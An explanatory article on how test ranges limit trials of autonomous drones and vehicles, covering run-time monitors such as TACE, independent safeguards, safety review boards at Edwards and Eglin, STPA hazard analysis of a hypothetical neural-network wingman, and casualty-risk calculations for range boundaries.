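# Safety limits in trials of autonomous systems: the working groups that set them and the stops, overrides and power cut-offs that enforce them

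## Why do trials of autonomous systems need physical limits?

An autonomous system is a machine that works towards a goal without a person steering it, such as a drone that plans its own route or a driverless truck. Engineers test these machines on a test range, a controlled area of land, sea or air with its own safety staff, away from the public. Before a trial begins, a working group of engineers, testers and safety staff proposes where the machine may go, what it may do there and how to stop it. Autonomous systems need such limits more than ordinary machinery does, because the software that would normally keep them operating safely is still being tested.

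In late February 2019, a US Air Force team at Edwards Air Force Base in California launched a small drone by hand and let new software fly it towards the virtual border of its permitted airspace. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) describes the safeguard, a Johns Hopkins University program called TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments). TACE monitored the commands passing between the computer that ran the autonomy software and the autopilot that steered the aircraft. If the drone came too close to another test aircraft, left its airspace or lost contact with the ground, TACE would block the commands and send it to circle at a safe location that the team had chosen in advance. TACE turned the drone round as it neared the virtual border.

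If a fault in the new software steered the drone straight for a line like that one, the monitor would have to detect it, which requires a correct position, and the autopilot would have to respond to the monitor. If either failed, someone on the ground would have to see the drone leaving and still have a working radio link to it. If that failed too, a person beyond the line would be protected only by distance and any device that can end the flight outright.

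On 25 July 2019 the same unit repeated the exercise with a jet-powered drone about 12 feet long. According to Casem, in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, it could reach about 250 knots, whereas the earlier aircraft flew at 30. During a one-second delay, an aircraft travels about 15 metres at 30 knots and nearly 130 metres at 250 knots, and at the higher speed each kilogram carries almost seventy times the kinetic energy. Jeff Jessen, the unit's chief engineer, said the plan was to let the aircraft fly itself out of bounds so that TACE would have to take over.

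### Hazard, risk and the safe state

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, issued by its test office in September 2025 as advice to testers, defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals without outside control. That covers software ranging from long sets of hand-written rules to neural networks. A learning-enabled system gets some of its behaviour from machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from data. A system counts as learning-enabled whether engineers freeze it after training or it keeps adjusting itself during the trial.

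A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A drone that might cross its boundary is a hazard wherever it flies, but the risk is small over empty desert and large over a crowded car park, even with the same software. Limits on a trial are therefore useful even before anyone understands the fault they guard against, because they can lower the risk before engineers find the hazard.

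The limits that help depend on the trial. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines a hypothetical flight test, code-named Have Leash, in which a neural network flies an autonomous wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The manoeuvre deliberately brings the two aircraft close together, so a boundary around the range does not protect the lead pilot from a collision. The design therefore includes a separate monitor that tracks both aircraft and the network's output, and intervenes to prevent a collision or keep the wingman inside its permitted area.

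When something goes wrong, the machine needs a safe state to go to, such as halted, hovering or landed. Halting is usually enough for a truck on level ground. A boat with its engine off may drift out of the area, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so the drone at Edwards had to circle. Circling lasts only as long as the battery or fuel, and it needs a working autopilot and a usable position. If those have failed, the safest state left may be on the ground, where nobody is standing. A team does well to choose more than one safe state and to know which equipment each requires.

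### Testing to find faults

Engineers use developmental testing to find faults while they can still change the design. Operational testing checks whether a system is fit for use, with representative users and conditions as close as possible to the real ones. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the two as traditionally separate phases for Air Force aircraft. A design that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing.

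The committee concluded that this clear division, which had worked well for most Air Force weapons for seventy years, does not work for AI. Developers retrain a model as conditions change, and then have to evaluate the new model on both old and new conditions. A range's safety staff might therefore relax a limit because the software behaved well in early trials, then find that the machine is now running different software.

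A trial is more dangerous than ordinary use because it happens earlier. The Department of Defense acknowledges that autonomous systems may often have to be tested before anyone fully understands the safety issues. Weather, terrain, traffic and the behaviour of other machines could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations, and no programme can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

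Looking for a system's weaknesses adds to the danger of a trial. The department's recommended methods include an automated search through a simulation for regions where the system's behaviour changes sharply, which then become priorities for live testing. They also include failure path testing, in which testers give the system invalid or unexpected inputs to see how it fails. Live trials that follow this advice favour the conditions in which the machine performs worst. A range would learn rather little about those conditions from a good safety record in ordinary operation.

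Test teams use simulators extensively to provoke failures, but this works only if the simulated machine and surroundings are close enough to the real ones. The National Academies committee considered it certain that AI models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A simulator built on the same assumptions as the training data could easily miss the same conditions.

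Good safeguards also make teams willing to run riskier trials. The Department of Defense lists more aggressive exploratory testing as a benefit of run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor can take control from the autonomous system. According to Casem, Jessen hoped that TACE would allow trials of air-combat manoeuvres. This seems a reasonable trade-off, though a failed safeguard would do more harm in such trials than in the cautious ones through which people came to trust it.

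### The missing operator

The Department of Defense points out that proving something exists is far easier than proving it does not. To prove a machine safe, a tester has to show that hazards do not exist, and no number of uneventful flights can fully show that. This is even harder with an autonomous system, because the design removes the human operator, whom the department regards as an independent layer of safety.

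Operators spend years learning to avoid trouble, and presumably much of what they learn is never written into a specification. Someone now has to build that knowledge into the machine, or find out during a trial that it is missing. The department sees a large shift of responsibility from the user to the people who design, develop and test the system.

Operators are a useful safeguard even though they make mistakes. By the department's own account, accidents kill several people and destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment every year, even with highly trained operators at the controls. But pilot fatigue and coding errors are different sorts of failure and seldom strike at the same moment, so the pilot and the software each have a fair chance of catching the other's mistakes. Without a pilot, nothing will catch a coding error unless the test team adds another safeguard.

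Specialists surveyed at a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems ranked safety as the most critical challenge. The Pentagon's test office had sponsored similar workshops in 2015 and 2019, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* web page. The surveys justify the department's attention to safety because they show what experienced people worry about, but they don't measure how often accidents happen.

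The department's list of what makes matters worse is more useful to a test team. It includes nearby people or valuable property, remote or late supervision, software that nobody can inspect properly, and a safety monitor that developers add only after the initial design. The department also warns against "fly-fix-fly", the habit of waiting for a safety failure and then repairing it. On the day of a trial, a range can move people away. Opaque software arrives with the machine, so the range can only limit where the software can take it. The guidebook is advisory and does not cover organisational roles, so it does not settle who chooses those limits.

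### Layers of protection

Test teams can put several kinds of protection between a fault and a person. In the order in which a team would normally want to rely on them, they are:

1. Limits on place and time put the trial where a fault can do little harm. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports a recent case, in which an uncrewed combat jet fired a missile at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert.
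2. Passive restraints, such as a tether or a hard stop (a part that physically blocks movement beyond a set point), hold the machine by their own strength. They need no signal and no decision, but few of them suit an aircraft in free flight.
3. An automatic monitor, or watchdog, compares the machine's state with its limits and takes control before the machine breaks one. TACE is an example.
4. A manual override lets a person take control while the system keeps running. It works only if that person notices in time and has a working link to the machine.
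5. A final stop ends the movement, whether through an emergency stop, a power cut-off that removes energy from the motors, or a flight termination system that ends an aircraft's flight. It may cost the team the machine, which is a good reason to keep it for last.

An empty area and a strong tether still protect people when every computer and radio has failed. The monitor, the override and the final stop all include equipment that has to work when something goes wrong. If that equipment shares anything with the system under test, a single fault could disable both.

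### Independence

Several safeguards are better than one only to the extent that they fail separately. Suppose, for illustration, that three safeguards each fail on one occasion in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of all three failing together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three depend on one satellite-navigation receiver that fails on one occasion in a thousand, that chance rises to about one in a thousand, and a fourth safeguard that used the same receiver would barely reduce it. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason a common-cause failure.

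A safeguard is least reliable when it depends on the system under test, because the team is running the trial on a system it does not yet trust. The US Navy saw an early example on 2 August 2010, during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland of the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter with a gross weight of 3,150 pounds (about 1,400 kilograms). FlightGlobal reported that ground operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. The aircraft was programmed to return to base if this happened, but "that did not happen as planned," a Navy commander said in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. It flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city according to a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

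The Fire Scout was following a preprogrammed route, so it was much less autonomous than the machines that ranges test now, but they share its weakness. When the link was lost, the operator could no longer override the aircraft manually, and the fallback was a routine in the aircraft's own software, where the Navy later found what it called a software anomaly. The operator regained control by switching to another ground control station, which was separate equipment, though only at one end of the link. The Navy then restricted the aircraft's operations.

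Separation can begin inside the software. The Department of Defense recommends code isolation, in which developers keep safety-critical programs such as flight control apart from other programs and use separate development environments for the two, so that a failure in one does not spread to the other. It also describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, one that always responds the same way to the same conditions. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones that applied this principle. The safety functions ran independently of an autopilot that had no assurance of its own, and either the automatic system or a pilot could carry out the emergency action. Many commercial drones lack this separation because the geofence, the software that should keep them inside an area, typically runs on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot.

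A team also has to check which software a safeguard depends on. TACE is separate from the autonomy software above it, but it relies on the autopilot below to fly the aircraft to its safe location. A YFQ-42, the type of jet that later fired the missile over the Mojave, crashed in April 2026. The manufacturer's president traced the crash to a glitch in a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A watchdog that acts by sending commands to the autopilot is little help against such a fault. Protection then has to come from equipment that bypasses the autopilot, such as a separate flight termination system, and from empty ground under the flight path.

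## Who sets the limits, and how does a working group reach them?

Someone has to decide how much empty ground a trial needs and which safeguards must be working before it starts. "Test analysis working group" is not a standard title for the people who do this, and no official body seems to have that name. The closest match may be a technical working group on automated driving at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but it works on how to measure safety, not on setting limits for a particular trial.

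Three groups usually propose the limits: a test planning team, which designs the trial; a system safety working group, which studies the hazards of the machine itself; and a range safety office, which protects people and property on and around the range. A safety review board, whose members have no stake in the trial, then examines the proposal, and a commander or manager decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

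Two US Air Force bases have published their procedures in detail. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) describes the process at Edwards. The rules at Eglin, in Florida, come from an instruction by the Air Force Test Center (2018), the parent organisation of both bases' test wings, and a local supplement dated October 2020. Edwards now uses a November 2022 edition of that instruction, so some details at Eglin may have changed.

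### From test plan to hazard analysis

Suppose a unit at Edwards wants to test whether new route-planning software turns an uncrewed jet round in time as it flies towards a virtual boundary at higher and higher speeds. The project engineer is responsible overall for the safety plan and for keeping the trial within it. A project safety lead writes most of the plan, with help from the unit's test safety officer and someone who operates the aircraft.

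The team first needs a test plan, which covers what it wants to learn and which manoeuvres it will fly. Technical reviewers check the plan before the safety review begins. This order makes sense because no risk is justified if the trial can't show the team what it wants to learn.

Because the jet has no crew, the trial also needs a range safety operational plan, which the range safety office writes with the project safety lead. The range generally also makes its own risk assessment. If it rates the risk higher than the review board does, the team must tell both the board and the commander who will approve the trial.

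The team then looks for hazards that the trial creates or makes worse. Bird strikes don't normally count, since every aircraft faces them, but they do if the trial exposes the aircraft to more birds than usual. Hazards in the first tests of a new system also count, because nobody has yet established what normal operation looks like. This last rule probably covers most trials of new autonomy software.

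Each of these hazards gets its own test hazard analysis, a form with a fixed set of entries. For the jet, one hazard would be leaving the permitted airspace. The team lists the causes, such as a faulty route or a wrong position, and the effects if nobody controls the hazard. It then matches each control to a cause or effect and writes down what people will do if the hazard occurs anyway. Finally, it rates how severe and how likely an accident would be, assuming all the controls are in place.

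If the team lists a watchdog as a control, the rating already partly relies on the watchdog working, so a reviewer who doubts the watchdog should question the rating too. Some organisations rate risk before mitigation, so their "medium" may mean something quite different from Edwards'.

### Turning a worry into a limit

The most effective control removes the hazard, either by changing the design or by not flying the test. Otherwise the team can change the method, add a safety device, or fit warning instruments. Demsher recommends procedures and training where changing the design or the method is impractical.

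Changing the method often means building up gradually. The jet might fly the whole test in simulation, then fly slowly towards a practice boundary several kilometres inside the real one, and only then go faster. Each step needs criteria for continuing and, more importantly, for stopping. For example, the team might agree to stop if the jet turns more than one second later than the simulation predicted. Agreeing on that number is much easier before the flight than afterwards, when the schedule is slipping and the late turn did no harm.

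Limits also need precise wording. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems lists subjective, incomplete or untestable requirements among the common difficulties. Edwards tries to avoid these by asking for "shall" statements that specify who does what, and when. It rules out phrases like "if able" because they don't reliably require anything. "The test conductor shall end the run if the jet comes within two kilometres of the boundary" gives one person a definite job, whereas "Keep well clear of the boundary" would be useless as a limit because it specifies neither a person nor a distance.

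The conductor needs good data to do that job, so the team decides which measurements are essential for safety. Engineers check these against set limits throughout each test run, or throughout the whole flight if the aircraft can't fly safely without them. The trial generally doesn't go ahead if any of them is missing. The jet's team would stop if it lost the position signal, even if the aircraft seemed to be behaving perfectly.

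### The safety review board

A board at Edwards needs at least a chair, a technical reviewer and an operations reviewer, who knows how people fly or run that type of system. Other specialists join as the trial requires. An analyst of flight termination systems would attend if the jet carried such a system. The range safety office attends when an uncrewed trial involves the command systems that keep the aircraft flying.

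Reviewers must be independent, meaning that they have no personal stake, financial or reputational, in the trial's success and weren't directly responsible for writing the plan. Edwards generally advises against using the main contractor's staff because they may have such a stake. Someone who helped with the safety plan or will take part in the trial can still be a reviewer, although riskier trials call for more independence. The Air Force Test Center is stricter about the chair, who must be a government employee outside the control of the organisation running the trial and have direct access to the commander.

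In the ideal timetable, the team asks for a review 40 days before the trial, sends out the documents a week later and meets the board 28 days before the trial. Reviewers must normally have at least three working days to read the documents, and Demsher recommends five, or more for a complex trial. Three days seems short for software that even its developers may not fully understand. Teams can show reviewers their drafts early, and probably should when the trial involves an autonomous system.

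The board can recommend changes to the plan but cannot force them on the test team, which controls what the plan contains. However, the chair can assign the team problems to solve and decides when a solution is good enough, and an unsolved problem may keep part of the trial from going ahead. The board also sets the risk level. The commander who will approve the trial has no say in that level and should normally stay away from the meeting to avoid swaying the board.

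Each hazard gets a risk level, and then the trial as a whole gets one. The overall level must be at least as high as the worst hazard's, and can be higher because the board also considers the team's experience, the complexity of the trial and the chance of dangers nobody has thought of. Most of this is judgement. Demsher acknowledges that test programmes can rarely calculate meaningful probabilities for new and unproven systems, although ranges do use numerical criteria for danger to the public.

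If reviewers disagree, the chair tries to bring them to a consensus and makes the decision if that fails. A dissenting reviewer must still sign, but writes a comment that goes to the commander with the rest of the documents. This stops one person from blocking a trial indefinitely and ensures that the commander hears about any dispute before approving the trial.

Eglin combines some of the roles that Edwards keeps apart. A test engineer submits the first version of the safety plan. An engineer from the Test and Range Safety Office then serves as the programme's safety officer, chairs the board and publishes the final plan. One office therefore sees both the trial and the range, which should make it harder to overlook a hazard that involves both. But the chair may be judging a plan they helped to shape. Eglin's answer is that the office has no stake in the trial's cost, schedule or success.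 That removes the most obvious bias, but people can also grow attached to their own work, so outside reviewers are especially important at Eglin.

### Accepting the risk, and stopping the trial

The test execution authority is the person who permits a trial to begin and accepts whatever risk the controls have not removed. This person can attach conditions to the approval. At Edwards, a squadron commander can approve a low-risk trial and a group commander a medium-risk one. Authority to approve high-risk trials belongs to the commander of the test center, who delegated it to the commander of the test wing in August 2024.

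When an aircraft flies between ranges, a team could easily overlook the risk to the public along the way. The wing commander accepts that risk in the airspace and facilities the base controls. But if a unit at Edwards sends an aircraft through public airspace to the Navy's range at Point Mugu, on the coast, the authority who approved the trial is also responsible for the risk to people under its route. The commander at Point Mugu takes over when the aircraft arrives.

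If the jet turns late and crosses its limit, that is an unexpected test event. So are unplanned damage, a failed control and a hazard that occurs more often than the team predicted. Even a result that is worse than the simulation predicted counts. This is useful with autonomous systems because a harmless surprise may be the first sign that nobody understands the software as well as they thought.

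The team must pause the trial as soon as it suspects such an event, and consult an independent safety officer. If the officer confirms the event, the team informs the board and the approving commander, and must log it within one working day. The team then writes an amendment to the safety plan that explains what happened, what it believes the cause was and how it intends to continue. The chair may reconvene the board.

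The trial is deliberately easier to stop than to restart. A suspicion is enough to stop it, but once someone has suspended it for safety, only the authority who approved the affected tests, or a higher one, can let them resume.

Unrelated parts of the trial may continue in the meantime if the team and the safety officer agree. This is often sensible with ordinary equipment, since a landing gear fault may have nothing to do with the radar. It is harder to justify when one neural network flies every manoeuvre, because a strange turn at the boundary might have the same cause as one anywhere else. If the team retrains the network to fix the problem, it may also need new approval for the changed software.

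### Looking for unsafe commands

An aircraft can leave its airspace even when every part works as designed, if one part sends a command that is wrong for the situation. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such unsafe commands as well as the broken parts that people naturally think of when filling in a hazard form.

The analysts start with a diagram of everything that controls something else, people included, and of the feedback that each controller receives. For every command, they then consider four ways in which it could be dangerous:

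- Someone or something gives the command when it is unsafe to do so.
- Nobody gives the command when safety requires it.
- The command comes too early or too late.
- The command lasts too long or ends too soon.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to Have Leash, the hypothetical formation flight in which a neural network flies the wingman. The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft but carries a safety pilot who can take over at any time.

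The analysts began with five losses they wanted to prevent: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. They then identified six hazards that could lead to these losses. One hazard, leaving the permitted airspace, could lead to any of the first four losses.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the aircraft shall not leave the permitted airspace. The constraint is clear, but nobody could use it to run a trial because it specifies only the desired result, not how to achieve it.

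The analysts traced the path of commands through the aircraft. The neural network sends its commands to a monitor, which can correct them. A selector then passes either the monitor's command or the safety pilot's to the aircraft.

They found several ways the monitor could fail to keep the aircraft inside the boundary. Its calculation might take so long that the right command arrives too late. It might send a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots. Or the aircraft might already be so close to the boundary, and flying so fast, that no turn will keep it inside.

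In that last case, the software, radio and monitor all work correctly, but the crew switched on the neural network in the wrong place. A search for faulty parts could easily miss this.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore called for a check, before each test run, that the wingman starts far enough from the boundary and the lead aircraft for the monitor to protect it. They debated whether the monitor should make this check, but decided to put it in the crew's controls so that the pilot gets a warning before the settings reach the monitor.

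How far is far enough? The study's formula for the radius of a turn gives a rough idea:

$$R = \frac{v^2}{11.26\,\tan\phi}$$

Here R is the radius in feet, v is the speed in knots and φ is the bank angle. At 300 knots and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 8,000 feet. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs that much room to turn parallel to it. If the monitor and the aircraft together take two seconds to react, the aircraft covers another 1,000 feet before it starts to turn.

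In this example, the limit might read, "The safety pilot shall not activate the neural network within 9,000 feet of the boundary at 300 knots." That distance, about 2.7 kilometres, includes no allowance for wind or position errors. Unlike the original constraint, this limit specifies a person, an action and a distance, and anyone in the control room can see whether the pilot is following it.

The analysis also identified limits that the monitor would not enforce. The wingman could lose control if it flew through the lead aircraft's jet wash, the rough air behind its engines. The analysts wanted the wingman to stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead had flown in the previous minute, but the monitor does not account for jet wash. They therefore made the safety pilot responsible for this limit and required that the pilot know the monitor would not enforce it. This seems to me one of the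 method's most practical benefits, because people can easily assume that a safety monitor covers every danger.

STPA also suits learning-enabled systems because analysts can study the effects of a bad command from a neural network without explaining why the network might give it. The analysts could therefore treat the network as a box that might produce almost anything, and concentrate on the safeguards between it and the aircraft.

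The study can't show that STPA prevents accidents, because Have Leash was a hypothetical flight and its requirements were at an early stage. The lists also become long and repetitive, which makes it easier for a tired reviewer to miss an important line. The study attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so a review board would still have to judge which deserve the most attention.

The diagram shows that the ground station, the lead aircraft and the wingman can each stop the trial at any time over a safety concern. The wingman's safety pilot has the final say because they should always be able to see the lead aircraft.

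### British and French approaches

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) organise the same material differently, in a set of templates written for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. The templates are meant to help people argue that an autonomous system with machine learning is safe, and they cover safety requirements, hazard analysis and the design of a safety monitor.

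A safety argument breaks a main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the jet, the main claim might be that it will stay inside its airspace, which would rest on smaller claims about the monitor, the position signal and the autopilot. A hazard form can list the monitor as a control without giving any reason to trust it, whereas a good safety argument shows where evidence is missing. The British templates are meant for deployment and operation, so a team would need to cut them down for a single trial. The two approaches can also be combined, and Hobbs and colleagues were already using their STPA results to build an argument of this kind.

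In France, *Rapport de référence sur les principes et processus de validation*, by de Sousa Fernandes, Sovignet and colleagues, examined how to validate automated road transport and how to divide the work. They came from a vehicle-testing company, a state transport safety service, a test site and two research institutions, and they worked within national decrees on automated road transport. Most of the people involved at Edwards answer to the same wing commander, who can settle their disagreements, but separate companies and public bodies have no such commander and depend much more on rules that spell out who is responsible for what.

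### Are the rules too strict for empty aircraft?

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected that test safety rules made for crewed systems can be needlessly strict when nobody is aboard. The objection has considerable merit, since many flight-test precautions exist to keep the crew alive, and if an uncrewed aircraft crashes in an empty desert, the loss is mostly money. Excessive caution can also make a system less safe, because a team that flies fewer trials will find fewer faults before the system enters service.

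Edwards already makes some allowances. The board rates the loss of a smaller uncrewed aircraft by its price, so a crash counts as catastrophic on that basis only if the direct cost reaches $2.5 million. A remotely operated aircraft may not need a flight termination system if the area it could endanger always stays within the base's main restricted area, away from people and valuable equipment. Teams can also use a shorter review for routine work if every reviewer agrees the risk is negligible.

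However, removing the crew protects only the crew. An uncrewed jet can still hit a chase aircraft, a fire engine or a house beyond the boundary. When a hazard has several credible outcomes, Edwards uses the one with the highest risk, so the assessment of a cheap aircraft should still account for the possibility that it could kill someone.

A sensible compromise is to ask whom each limit protects. Edwards does something similar when it is only supporting another organisation's trial of a new aircraft. The team can write a single hazard analysis for collisions with the base's staff, its property or outsiders, and include only the controls that protect them. The aircraft's owner is responsible for protecting the aircraft.

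The same approach would work for an aircraft with nobody aboard. In Have Leash, the monitor has to avoid manoeuvres that would injure the safety pilot, but Hobbs and colleagues noted that this limit applies only to the flight test if the aircraft will eventually fly uncrewed. Without a pilot aboard, the team can drop that limit and let the aircraft turn harder. It still needs the boundary, because the people beyond it are in just as much danger.

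## How are range boundaries and acceptable risk calculated?

A range team can protect people beyond the boundary either by containing the machine, so that nothing it does can reach them, or by showing that the chance of it hurting anyone is low enough. Containment depends mostly on speeds, delays and distances, which the team can measure. Showing that the risk is low enough also requires a probability of failure, which nobody can estimate well for software that has hardly flown.

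*Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (323-18, 2018) applies to experimental uncrewed aircraft. It comes from the Range Commanders Council, through which American military ranges and NASA agree on common practice. The council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (321-23, 2023) covers rockets, missiles and artillery. It excludes uncrewed aircraft, but its fuller set of risk limits makes it a useful comparison. Both appear to be the latest editions. They are only advice until a range adopts them, and a commander can waive them for a particular trial.

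### Containment

Both standards put containment first. According to the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001), ranges typically use containment for flight tests, for high-risk work and when nobody can predict how likely the vehicle is to fail. That describes almost any trial of new autonomy software. The Range Commanders Council (2023) still listed the supplement as current. Containment usually costs less and needs less data than a full risk assessment.

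To claim containment, a team has to know that the ground is empty and that the machine can't leave it. Staff can patrol the ground, watch it on video or fence it off. For an aircraft, an analyst might start with the fuel. At 50 metres a second, ten minutes of fuel takes an aircraft 30 kilometres, plus whatever distance it can glide. If empty desert extended further than that in every direction, the small fuel load would contain the aircraft without any electronics.

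Few ranges are that big, so the team looks for failures that could carry the aircraft out, such as a lost radio link or a jammed control surface. If the team finds any, the range may require a separate flight termination system. The team also has to check the route the aircraft would fly home on its own after losing its link. On an L-shaped range, a straight line home could cross land outside the boundary even though both ends are inside.

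One option under 323-18 for protecting other aircraft is to reserve a block of restricted airspace for the trial alone. The British military's *RA2320 Issue 5* similarly says that flights beyond the operator's sight should go ahead only with an approved means of detecting and avoiding other aircraft, or in segregated or controlled airspace as part of a layered approach to safety. In a danger area, the British term for airspace set aside for hazardous activity, the flight should also meet the range's own safety requirements.

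When a team can't contain the aircraft and has too little data to calculate the risk, the Range Commanders Council allows a qualitative assessment, as long as the person accepting the risk understands the assessment's limitations. The team must not fly the test unless someone has a compelling need for the data. The qualitative option could easily become a loophole for autonomy trials, where a lack of failure data is normal, so reviewers should question closely whether the need is compelling.

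### Expected casualties

When people might be in the way, the basic calculation multiplies three numbers:

$$E_c = P_f \times A \times D$$

Here E_c is the expected number of casualties, P_f is the probability that the machine fails and comes down, A is the area in which its debris can injure someone, and D is the number of people per unit area. A casualty means a serious injury or a death.

Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft has a one in 1,000 chance of crashing during a trial, that its debris can injure people within 100 square metres, and that ten people live on each square kilometre below. Since 100 square metres is 0.0001 square kilometres, the result is:

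$$0.001 \times 0.0001 \times 10 = 0.000001$$

That is one casualty per million trials. The limits in 321-23 use the same measure, with separate figures for any one person and for everyone at risk taken together:

| Casualties per million missions | Any one person | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the public | 1 | 100 |
| Limit for range staff | 10 | 300 |

"Range staff" here means the people needed for the mission and those doing essential work nearby who know about it. The Range Commanders Council compares their risk with that of other high-risk jobs. It compares the risk to the public, who didn't volunteer, with the background risk from other government-regulated activities. The public as a group also has a yearly limit of 3,000 per million, which thirty missions would reach if each were at the per-mission limit.

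In the example, the group's total risk is 1 per million, a hundredth of the public limit. Each person's risk depends on where the aircraft could fall. If it could fall anywhere within ten square kilometres, 100 people share the risk and each bears a hundredth of it. But if it could fall only within a tenth of a square kilometre, where one person lives, that person bears all the risk and is exactly at the individual limit. A range that checked only the group total could leave someone living next to the runway with far more risk than anyone else.

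For uncrewed aircraft, 323-18 instead requires less than one casualty per million flight hours. If the trial in the example lasts an hour, it narrowly fails this limit, though it would easily pass the rocket standard. The two limits are closer than they look because rocket flights are short and rare, while an aircraft may fly every day. A hundred one-hour flights at the hourly limit carry as much risk as one rocket launch at the group limit for the public.

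Expected casualties are an average, so they also don't show how many people a single accident could hurt. A one in 10,000 chance of hurting one person and a one in a million chance of hurting 100 people give the same expected casualties. Most people would consider the second worse, and the council has separate criteria for accidents with many victims.

### Where one in a million comes from

The one-in-a-million limit on casualty probability is partly a convention. Keese and Barton write in *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* that Sandia National Laboratories had long used it as the maximum for people not taking part in a hazardous test.

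The Range Commanders Council's 2001 supplement compares the limit with the risk from ordinary aviation. When Congress authorised a long-range missile proving ground in 1949, the legislative record included an assurance that test flights would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". The supplement reports that crashes of US naval aircraft killed an average of 1.8 people on the ground per million flight hours between 1980 and 1998. That rate would have exceeded the limit, but it is close enough to show that the limit is about the right size.

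The supplement counted only deaths. The 2018 standard keeps the same numerical limit but also counts serious injuries toward it, which makes the limit stricter. The historical comparison behind the limit is still based on deaths.

### Measuring the debris and counting the people

The supplement's full equation has two more factors, the chance that a person who is hit will die and the protection that buildings give. A cautious analyst sets both to one, which assumes that every hit kills and nobody is indoors. The equation then reduces to the three-part version above.

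The area in which debris can injure people depends on how the aircraft comes down. For a drone four metres long with a six-metre wingspan, the supplement adds a foot on every side to allow for the size of a person, so a drone that drops flat endangers about 30 square metres. If it glides in instead, moving ten metres forward for each metre it falls, it travels about 18 metres between head height and the ground. If it then slides for 30 metres, it endangers nearly 350 square metres in total, and the expected casualties are more than ten times those of the flat drop.

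Population figures can mislead because people live in clusters. Suppose a drone with a failure rate of 0.001 per hour and a debris area of 100 square metres flies for 59 minutes over land with one person per square kilometre, and for one minute over a town with 1,000. That one minute contributes about 17 times as much risk as the rest of the hour and takes the flight over the limit. An analyst therefore has to calculate the risk for each stretch separately and add the results. Census figures may also be years out of date, or may leave out summer visitors to a beach resort.

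### The weakest number

These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the failure probability. For an established aircraft, the team can estimate that probability from the accident record. The supplement gives the example of a drone with 700 mishaps in 100,000 flight hours, or 0.007 per hour. Data from a similar aircraft may be enough for a new variant, but similarity is a weak argument when the software has changed, because thousands of safe hours under human pilots provide little evidence about how safely a new program will fly the same airframe.

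A new system has only the hours it has flown so far. If failures occur at random at a constant rate p, the chance of flying for t hours without one is e^(−pt). Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$e^{-pt} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

The supplement's table for new aircraft follows this rule. After ten hours without a failure, a team can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 0.3 per hour. The table below extends the rule to 3,000 hours and gives the highest population density on the ground that keeps the risk within one casualty per million flight hours, again with 100 square metres of debris.

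| Hours flown without a failure | Highest plausible failures per hour | Population limit on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| None (assume one crash per hour) | 1 | 1 person per 100 km² |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 person per 30 km² |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1 person per 3 km² |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1 person per km² |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 10 people per km² |

A team would need about 3,000 hours without a failure to support the one in 1,000 used in the first example. With only ten failure-free hours, the same calculation gives 300 casualties per million flight hours. The supplement suggests assuming one crash per hour when there is no time or data for a better estimate. On that assumption, the ground has to be so empty that the team is, in effect, relying on containment again.

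Even this table may be too optimistic, because it assumes that failures are random and that neither the system nor its surroundings change. The supplement warns that these assumptions may not hold for the first flights. Software makes the problem worse, because a program that mishandles one corner of the boundary may fail there every time and nowhere else, so 300 safe hours in the middle of the range would not reveal the fault.

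A regulator can avoid arguments over the failure probability by fixing it. One method in the American rules for licensing rocket launch sites, reproduced by CustomsMobile, sets it at 0.10. With that figure, the first example would come to 100 casualties per million, which equals the group limit for the public in 321-23. Fixing the probability keeps teams from using optimistic estimates, but it also means they get no credit for collecting better evidence.

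A test team can also assume that the autonomy will fail and rely on the stop. If the software sends the vehicle toward the boundary once an hour and the stop fails one time in 1,000, the rate of escapes is again 0.001 per hour. This rate is much easier to support with evidence, because engineers can operate a stop thousands of times on a bench without flying anything. The approach works only if whatever breaks the autonomy doesn't also break the stop.

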